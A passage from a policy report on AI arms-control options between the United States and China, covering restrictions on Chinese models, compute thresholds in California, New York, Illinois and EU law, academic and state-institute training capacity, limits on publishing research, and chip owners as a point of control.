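A mutual promise would also have to address Chinese models that Americans already use. Washington has restricted these models most in government systems, where it can choose its own software without raising much of a free-speech question. The annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, according to another Lawfare article. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Its report relies on an Energy Department notice of 27 October that cites supply-chain and data-security risks.

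Private companies remain free to use DeepSeek. Microsoft offered the company's R1 to its cloud customers before the order, and Amazon started offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October, according to Global Times. Seven senators have asked the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models, citing the removal of Huawei's equipment from American telephone networks as a precedent. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can find a Huawei antenna on a roof more easily than a copy of Qwen on an office server.

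In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times reports that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it as a way to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. It was not clear whether the idea was gaining support. The chairmen of two House committees have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere about their use of Chinese AI. Bessent threatened sanctions in July over alleged copying of American models, but officials had not punished any Chinese AI company by the time the Straits Times report was published.

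The government could probably go further. The Commerce Department has powers over foreign technology that threatens national security, and in 2024 it used them to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order could stop American cloud providers from offering Kimi. Stopping a programmer from downloading Kimi at home would be much harder, and none of these measures would prevent Moonshot from publishing the next version.

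### No power, or no wish

These cases put the obstacles to an American promise in different places.

| Promise | Could Washington keep it? | Policy in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off foreign access to a hosted model | Yes in practice, though on doubtful legal authority | Used in June, then withdrawn |
| Test open models before release | Probably, with deadlines and court review | Testing is voluntary and exempts American open models |
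| Block new open weights above a danger threshold | Perhaps, but no court has tested it | No such rule, and officials want more open models |
| Block papers on training methods | Probably not | No such rule |
| Recall weights already published | No | None |

A treaty would not remove the constitutional limits. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the government cannot use an international agreement to escape the Bill of Rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires a ban on propaganda for war, but when the United States joined in 1992, it attached a reservation refusing to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. American negotiators would probably want a similar reservation in an AI treaty.

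Washington's unwillingness is easier to change. A president could end the testing exemption without Congress, and one serious attack using an American open model might persuade him to do so. But he could restore it just as easily, and he might not keep the promise even if a statute required him to. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times.

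## Size and compute thresholds that leave small developers out of the law

Congress has passed no comparable statute on advanced AI, but California, New York and Illinois now regulate the developers of the largest models, as does the European Union through its AI Act. A government turning a promise of restraint into domestic law would probably start from one of these four laws. All four use compute thresholds, and most developers of open-weight models are below the thresholds in the three state laws.

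### Who the four laws cover

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Such a developer must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework and report on its risk assessments.

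New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. The original act combined 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of more than $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment introduced the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois copied the thresholds in SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

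The table compares the texts of the four laws. For New York, it uses the amended act published by the New York State Senate.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold for the strictest duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
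| Open-source models | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from some paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk" |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempts academic AI research at accredited New York colleges, and the Empire AI consortium | No exemption, but sharing a model mainly for research is not deployment | Exempts models made solely for scientific research |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
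| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

The three states treat open and closed models alike. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so Meta would owe the same report whether it published a frontier model's weights or sold access to it. Illinois goes furthest in checking developers' claims. It alone requires an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

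A developer can cross the compute threshold and avoid the main fines, because all three states reserve them for large frontier developers. A start-up with a 10^26 FLOP model and little revenue has to report a serious incident, but the state's attorney general cannot seek the $1 million penalty if it doesn't. Such start-ups are quite possible, since Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling anything.

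The European threshold is more flexible because it is a presumption. A company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing one. Developers of smaller general-purpose models still have some duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. The Commission treats about 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so these lighter duties start at about a thousandth of the American threshold.

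### Whether federal law overrides the states

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

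The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025, a White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Political pressure has worked better so far. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill with the same thresholds as California's was "unfixable", and the bill failed in the state's Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

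Congress may still limit state AI laws. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have overridden them for three years. The later FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. But in November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, so a bill that keeps stricter state laws is more likely to pass than it was in the summer. Either version would change little for small developers, because the FRONTIER Act also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

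### Working out which side of the line a model is on

The six in the rule of thumb 6 × N × D is the approximate number of operations a computer performs per active parameter for each training token. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

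For DeepSeek-V3, the sum is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek also reported that the main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Dividing the total operations by the chip time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, a plausible speed for that chip, so the two published figures are at least consistent with each other.

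Z.ai's GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Z.ai trained GLM-5 with about twice as much computation as DeepSeek had used, but that is still only two-thirds of the EU's threshold and a fifteenth of California's.

By the same figures, DeepSeek would have needed about 80 million chip hours to reach 10^26 FLOP. At the rental price of $2 an hour that it used in its own accounts, this comes to roughly $160 million. Few universities could afford that, but a well-funded start-up could.

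The compute threshold also leaves out some very large companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi all have revenues many times the $500 million threshold. But no Chinese model was known to have reached 10^26 FLOP as of October 2026, so even Alibaba had no duties under SB 53 as a frontier developer. The largest Chinese training runs did pass the European compute threshold.

### Why legislators spare small developers

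The most obvious reason to exempt small developers is cost. In SB 53's findings, the legislature calls for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A safety framework or an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. An audit costing $1 million (an invented figure) would take up 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 20 per cent at a start-up that earns $5 million.

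Costs like these also affect competition. OpenAI can hire a compliance department and might not mind if a new rival has to do the same. At the debate Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who runs a trade group for technology companies, said that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. He also represents large companies, which would like a single national rule too, but the point about fixed costs is sound.

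Legislators also want to protect research. New York exempts it, and California's law includes a subsidy for start-ups and researchers in the form of a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). Leaving out small developers also makes the law easier to administer, since a small state office can read the safety frameworks of ten companies but not of ten thousand.

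California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The legislature partly conceded his point in its findings about smaller developers.

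### What the thresholds miss

The rule of thumb covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a much stronger reasoner, with about 147,000 more hours of chip time, some 5 per cent of what V3 had taken. The state laws count reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, but an extra 5 per cent would rarely push a model over it, even when it adds a great deal of ability. Other developers use far more compute at this stage. The American company xAI said in 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the first stage. If so, an outsider using the rule of thumb would miss about half the total.

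None of the four laws counts the computation people use when they run a model. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, and a user can run many copies at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if progress came mainly from using more computation in this way, it would derail governance based on training thresholds. He adds that open weights would matter less, because a person who downloads a model for free still has to pay for the chips to run it well. That cost might stop some hobbyists, but a well-funded criminal group or a hostile army could pay it.

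Sparse designs also keep models below compute thresholds. If DeepSeek had used all of V3's 671 billion parameters for every token, training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold. Sparsity lets developers get much of the benefit of size without the legal consequences, though it is not a pure loophole, because the dense version would probably have been a better model.

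A company could also split its training. Suppose it trains one model for programming and another for biology, each with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and sends each question to the better one. Customers would use a single product built with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither model would count as a frontier model under California law. The state laws add together the revenues of affiliated companies but have no similar rule for their computation, so it is open to argument whether the computation would be combined if two sister companies each did part of the work.

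Under-reporting would be easier still. The reports the three states require include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not how much computation went into it. A developer decides for itself whether it is over the threshold, and files nothing if it decides it is not. In Europe a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, and must keep records of training computation that officials can request. Even there, officials need a reason to suspect a company that has not notified them. When California's technology department reviews the definitions, it must consider how easily outsiders could verify the threshold. Its first review is due by 1 January 2027, though it can only recommend changes.

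### The argument over computation as a measure

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training computation is the best available first filter for general-purpose models. It correlates with what a model can do, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it. Other measures cost more or come too late, since nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before its release. But they also call computation an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use a threshold to decide which models officials should look at, and then rely on tests to decide what the developer must do.

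Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known criticism the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She considers the relationship between computation and risk highly uncertain and quick to change, and expects thresholds as governments have written them to fail. Better data, distillation and more computation when the model is used can all improve it without a larger training run. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B within a year of Falcon's release.

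The gap in that example is smaller when measured in FLOP, the unit the laws use. Falcon has over 20 times as many parameters, but Meta trained its small model on about four times as much text. By the rule of thumb, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, so the newer model did better with about a fifth of the computation. A fivefold fall within a year is still a serious problem for a fixed threshold. It supports Hooker's argument about change over time better than her argument that computation is a poor guide at any given moment.

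Hooker would accept thresholds that change with the field and combine compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want other evidence before anyone restricts a model, so in practice they and Hooker disagree mainly about how many dangerous models an initial compute threshold would miss. Missing some may be tolerable under a transparency law but much less so under a treaty, since one missed model with open weights could be copied everywhere.

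In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies that spend a great deal on AI research and development, whatever the size of their models. This would cover a company that split its training or relied on a clever design. The revenue test in the state laws is a crude step in this direction, but it only narrows the group that the compute threshold has already selected. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would also miss a small developer with a dangerous model, which is the case that worries Hooker.

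A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as training budgets grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90 per cent ranges). The research group Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. If the forecast is right, legislators who wanted to regulate a handful of companies will have to raise their thresholds or regulate more companies.

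Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold. A law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest run so far would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. That is convenient for a regulator, but, as with the top-ten test in Beijing's draft, a dangerous model could fall outside the law just because others had overtaken it. With a fixed threshold, dangerous models may eventually fall outside the law as training requires less computation.

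### What a treaty could take from these laws

If the United States and China adopted California's threshold in a treaty, nearly all the duties would fall on American companies, and China would give up almost nothing. Some American models would be exempt too. OpenAI would have duties for its flagship but none for its much smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B.

The European threshold would cover a few Chinese models. To also cover DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5, the two governments would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which in Europe would also cover the Swiss universities behind Apertus. Negotiators would then face the same objections about cost and research that led legislators to exempt small developers.

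Even for developers above the threshold, the state laws mostly require disclosure. In 2025 New York's legislature voted to forbid large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a commitment to restraint, but the amended act has no such rule. It does require large frontier developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and those that don't face a fine of $1,000 a day. The European Commission has a stronger power, since it can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, though not copies people have already downloaded.

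Washington would also be relying on state laws that its own Justice Department has orders to challenge. A federal statute would solve that problem, but if it kept the 10^26 threshold, it would not cover smaller training runs. A start-up in either country could train a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publish the weights without either government breaking its promise.

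## University laboratories and state-backed research institutes

Academics are far behind companies in training models, and hardly any university could train one with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or even a tenth of that. But a restraint agreement would also have to take account of what academics publish, because companies everywhere use their methods, and a better training method lets every other developer do more with the chips it already has.

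### What academics can train

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia. A shortage of chips explains much of this. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions around the world. A typical respondent could use four graphics chips for days at a time, 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and only 10 per cent had access to H100s. The sample is small, and the typical researcher may have better chips now than when the survey was done in April 2024.

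The biggest open models from universities and non-profits come from a few groups with unusual funding. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 trained its 32-billion-parameter model on up to 1,024 H100s. The work took about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Four A100s, an older Nvidia chip common in universities, would need about 67 years to do the main training run at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Alibaba used about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen3-8B, by the estimate in *UberWeb* (2026), which is more than Ai2 used for a model four times the size.

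| Model | Trained by | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B (2022) | Tsinghua University and Z.ai | 130 billion | 0.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Ai2 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss universities | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 23 billion | Not stated | Probably below 10^25 FLOP |

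The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI, 2026) calls K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in history, meaning that it includes the training data and code as well as the weights. The university would have needed to train the model on about 72 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times as many as Z.ai used for GLM-5. *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, from the university's own Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), reports results close to those of the best open models but usually behind them. GLM-5.2 did better on 14 of the 17 tests for which both have scores.

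American academics can also apply for time on shared machines, mainly through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's computer science, leads the pilot. NSF says it has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, but most are small. One award gave David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer (NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*). The cloud company Voltage Park promised the whole scheme one million H100 hours, less than the roughly 1.4 million that Ai2 needed for one model.

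The Department of Energy's machines are much more powerful. Lux, which opened to scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026, has more than 4,000 AMD chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, the whole machine could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five months. But no academic will get the whole machine, because half its time goes to the Genesis Mission, the government's AI-for-science programme, and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

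The department also plans a system called Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia chips (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*). If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, Solstice could reach 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks. But in July 2026 Argonne National Laboratory was still looking for partners to build a centre of that size, and expected the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private money (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). So the American researchers most likely to cross a treaty threshold would be using a national laboratory's machine, and the government could prevent the run by refusing them computer time.

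### China's state institutes

Public figures for the Chinese institutes are patchy and mostly old. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a 2021 model with 200 billion parameters, using 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. The laboratory's Cloud Brain II machine had about 4,000 of those chips and a peak speed of around 10^18 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the machine could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month but would need eight years to perform 10^26. The laboratory has planned a successor about 16 times as fast, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in six months.

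The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence attracted attention in 2021 with WuDao 2.0, a sparse model with 1.75 trillion parameters, but has since become better known for smaller models and shared software. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built its Intern-S1 of July 2025 on a Qwen model from Alibaba, so even a well-funded state laboratory found it easier to start from a company's weights. The laboratory then trained the model on another five trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP with 28 billion active parameters.

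Tsinghua University's large training runs have moved to its spin-off, Z.ai. The two trained GLM-130B together in 2022, using 768 A100 GPUs for about two months. Four years later, Z.ai's GLM-5 took more than 20 times as much computation.

China also has the fastest supercomputer on the Top500 list, LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. The list ranks machines on high-precision arithmetic, which AI developers mostly avoid, so LineShine's rank is a poor guide to what anyone could train on it. An American negotiator would still want to know who gets time on the machine, because a state centre could lend it to an institute or company without any new chip purchases.

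### Who answers for a laboratory

The Chinese government would find it hard to deny responsibility for the institutes. A provincial laboratory such as Peng Cheng may well count as an organ of the state, and China's Higher Education Law puts the presidents of public universities under the leadership of a Communist Party committee. The Beijing Academy describes itself as a non-profit, so to hold China responsible for one of its projects, another government might have to show that Chinese officials directed that project. Those officials could certainly stop a project, because the academy depends on state support. Z.ai is a company with private shareholders, so the government would have to restrain it in the same way as Moonshot or DeepSeek.

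Under the 2001 Articles, a country's organs include those of its regions. The University of California is a California state institution, so the United States might be internationally responsible for a model from Berkeley but not for one from Stanford, which is private. Washington still cannot simply give Berkeley orders, because Congress may not compel state officials to carry out a federal programme. It could, however, include public universities in a law that covered every developer.

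The federal government has more influence through funding than through ownership. It pays for a little over half of the research at American universities. Ai2 isn't a university, but it also depends on federal money. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a new $152 million computing cluster, funded with $75 million from NSF under a cooperative agreement and $77 million from Nvidia. In the next such agreement, NSF could require Ai2 to test its models before releasing them, or to withhold any that fail. Energy Department awards already include terms about results. Teams in the Genesis Mission usually own their inventions, but the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

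The courts limit the conditions that the US government can attach to funding. In 2006 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold money from universities that kept military recruiters off campus. In 2013 it struck down a rule that required health charities to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal grants, because the rule governed what they said outside the funded work. NSF could therefore probably restrict the release of a model trained with its money, but it would have much more trouble using a grant to control what the same professor publishes with a donor's money.

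A president who used research funding to make universities observe an AI treaty could expect some to fight and others to settle. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's research grants while demanding changes in how the university was run. Harvard sued, and a federal judge ruled in its favour that September. Columbia, which had also lost grants, agreed to pay more than $200 million to settle. Both disputes were about campus politics, so they are only indirect evidence of how universities would respond to pressure over AI.

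Scarcer grant money could strengthen or weaken the government's influence over university researchers. Allen and Taufer report that the share of applications that NSF funds fell from 26 to 19 per cent in the 2025 financial year, and that it made about a fifth fewer new grants. Researchers who get a grant will be keener to keep it. But the others may turn to companies, and grant conditions don't cover work such as a doctoral student's summer internship at Google. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) notes that some academics already use the computing clusters of Google, Meta and Nvidia through joint projects and student internships.

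### The exclusion for fundamental research

Section 734.8 of the export regulations leaves most academic work uncontrolled by excluding research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford can therefore work on a new, unpublished training method without the university needing a licence. The rule stems from a directive President Reagan signed in 1985, which said the government should classify federally funded university research where national security requires control, and otherwise leave the results unrestricted as far as possible.

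The fundamental research exclusion in US export controls applies only if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. If NSF carried out a treaty by giving itself the right to block papers from a grant, work under that grant could lose the exclusion. The university might then need a licence before letting its foreign students see controlled parts of the work. Many universities refuse such contracts, so NSF might end up with few applicants from the departments it most wanted to restrain.

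Beijing has left itself more room to restrict publication. Its draft export controls cover some unpublished training methods, and it could tell a state institute not to submit a paper.

### Methods that spread

Two methods from Stanford show how widely academic research can spread. The first, FlashAttention, came from Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo in 2022. A language model compares every token in a text with every other, so 8,000 tokens produce a table of 64 million scores. Earlier software wrote the whole table to the chip's large but slow memory and then read it back. FlashAttention computes the table in small blocks in the chip's fast memory and never stores the whole table. It gives the same answers apart from rounding, and Dao's team used it to train GPT-2, an older model, about three times as fast as with a standard program.

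Developers adopted it widely because they could drop it into existing software. Khandelwal and colleagues used it, along with other published techniques, to cut a small model's training time on four A100s from 41 days to 18. IFM recommends a later version for running K2 Horizon.

The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Developers used to train a separate model to score answers and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer could skip both steps by adjusting the model to reduce

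−log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

for each pair of answers. Here r is the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give that answer than it was at the start, β controls how far it may drift, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. Meta used DPO for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Ettinger and colleagues used it for Olmo 3.

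US researchers also use methods developed in China. In 2024, DeepSeek's researchers and colleagues at Tsinghua and Peking universities published a form of reinforcement learning that requires less computing power, and Ai2 built on it for Olmo 3. Any limit on publication would therefore have to cover companies as well as academics.

A team doesn't need a big computing cluster to find such methods. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports the finding in its title for language research, although it cites an earlier study in which researchers with more graphics chips did get more citations. Citations are a poor measure of danger in any case. A method matters for a treaty if developers can use it on a much larger model, as they could with both of the Stanford methods.

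### Whether a treaty should restrict research

The argument for restricting training methods is that better methods weaken every other limit. Ai2's Olmo Hybrid, built with support from the NSF agreement, needed about half as much training data as earlier models in some cases. By the usual rule of thumb, half the tokens means half the computation. If that saving held at the largest scale, a developer bound by a treaty ceiling of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could train a model that used to take 10^26 without breaking the treaty. A published method is also as hard to recall as published weights. For these reasons, MIRI's draft treaty would ban research into better training algorithms.

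Physicists tried something similar before the Second World War. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments on nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published that spring. American journals held back papers on fission from 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known Western scientists had stopped publishing on the subject, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Secrecy may still have delayed other bomb projects. But building a bomb also required uranium and large factories, whereas someone who reads about a better AI training method may need only the chips they already own.

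The number of researchers is a bigger difference. A few dozen people could have stopped most publication on fission in 1939, whereas NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025. To restrict publication in AI, reviewers would have to identify the dangerous papers before anyone had tried their methods on a large model. FlashAttention was about moving data within a chip, and an official in 2022 would probably not have flagged it as a threat to arms control.

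Biologists have had more success with voluntary restraint, at least for short periods. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists called for a pause in some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Scientists observed the pause until after the Asilomar conference of 1975, and the National Institutes of Health then made safety rules a condition of its grants. But the rules covered how to do the experiments safely, and scientists could still publish the results.

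A 2011 dispute over bird flu research is closer to what a treaty would need. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details, and flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause that ended up lasting about a year. The board then reversed itself, and both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his final manuscript to *Science*. It granted the licence, but the case shows that a democracy can require one for a scientific paper.

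Academics would object to an AI version on grounds of safety as well as freedom. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends giving universities more public computing power, with priority for research on safety, security and how models work internally. Cheaper training also helps those researchers. In November 2026 Ai2 released a set of small models, none above 2.7 billion parameters, with copies saved throughout training so that outsiders can study how abilities develop. A ban on efficient training would hurt a group with four chips more than a company with 100,000, and the company could keep improving its methods in private.

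A narrower rule might avoid some of these problems. A 2012 American policy required extra review of federally funded work on 15 named pathogens and toxins when it involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a disease more harmful. An AI agreement could ask both governments to review research they fund on specific dangerous capabilities, such as training agents to break into networks. Such a rule would not affect most academics. But it would also not cover general improvements in training methods, and nobody has a list of those comparable to the list of 15 pathogens and toxins.

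## Chip owners and cloud providers as the point of control

Conditions on research grants would not reach a start-up funded by investors, but the start-up still needs chips, which it usually rents. Regulating the chips' owners instead of thousands of developers would work only if the owners can tell what their customers are doing and nobody can train anything dangerous on chips that escape notice.

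### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI compares chips by peak speed and converts them into H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

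An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), gave China a larger share. It listed some 500 large AI machines and found 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. It counted machines by location rather than by owner and covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, so the two studies don't show that China's share fell by two-thirds. It also found that companies' share of the listed computing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities shrank.

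Control is harder than these shares suggest. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, or 0.15 per cent of the chips sold. Nearly a quarter of the world's stock belongs to neither the five hyperscalers nor Chinese companies, and it could support about 160 such runs at once.

The price of the chips is more helpful to a government. At the 2025 price in MIRI's draft treaty, $500,000 for 16 H100s, 29,000 chips would cost about $900 million, and few buyers can spend that much without anybody noticing. But a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would need fewer than 1,000 chips, which cost about $30 million.

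Even leading AI companies commonly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of them. A government that wanted to check what either company was training could ask Microsoft or Amazon as well as the company itself.

### Where Chinese developers and start-ups get theirs

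Epoch AI's 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, tries to include them:

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
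| Total | 2.8 million (90 per cent range 1.8 to 4.8 million) |

A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from what Chinese models need for training and use, and reached nearly the same figure. The estimate for rented chips, which make up over a third of the total, is the least certain part. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented chips to supply only about 24 per cent of China's computing power at the end of 2026 and 31 per cent a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The institute made that forecast in October, before the new American rule.

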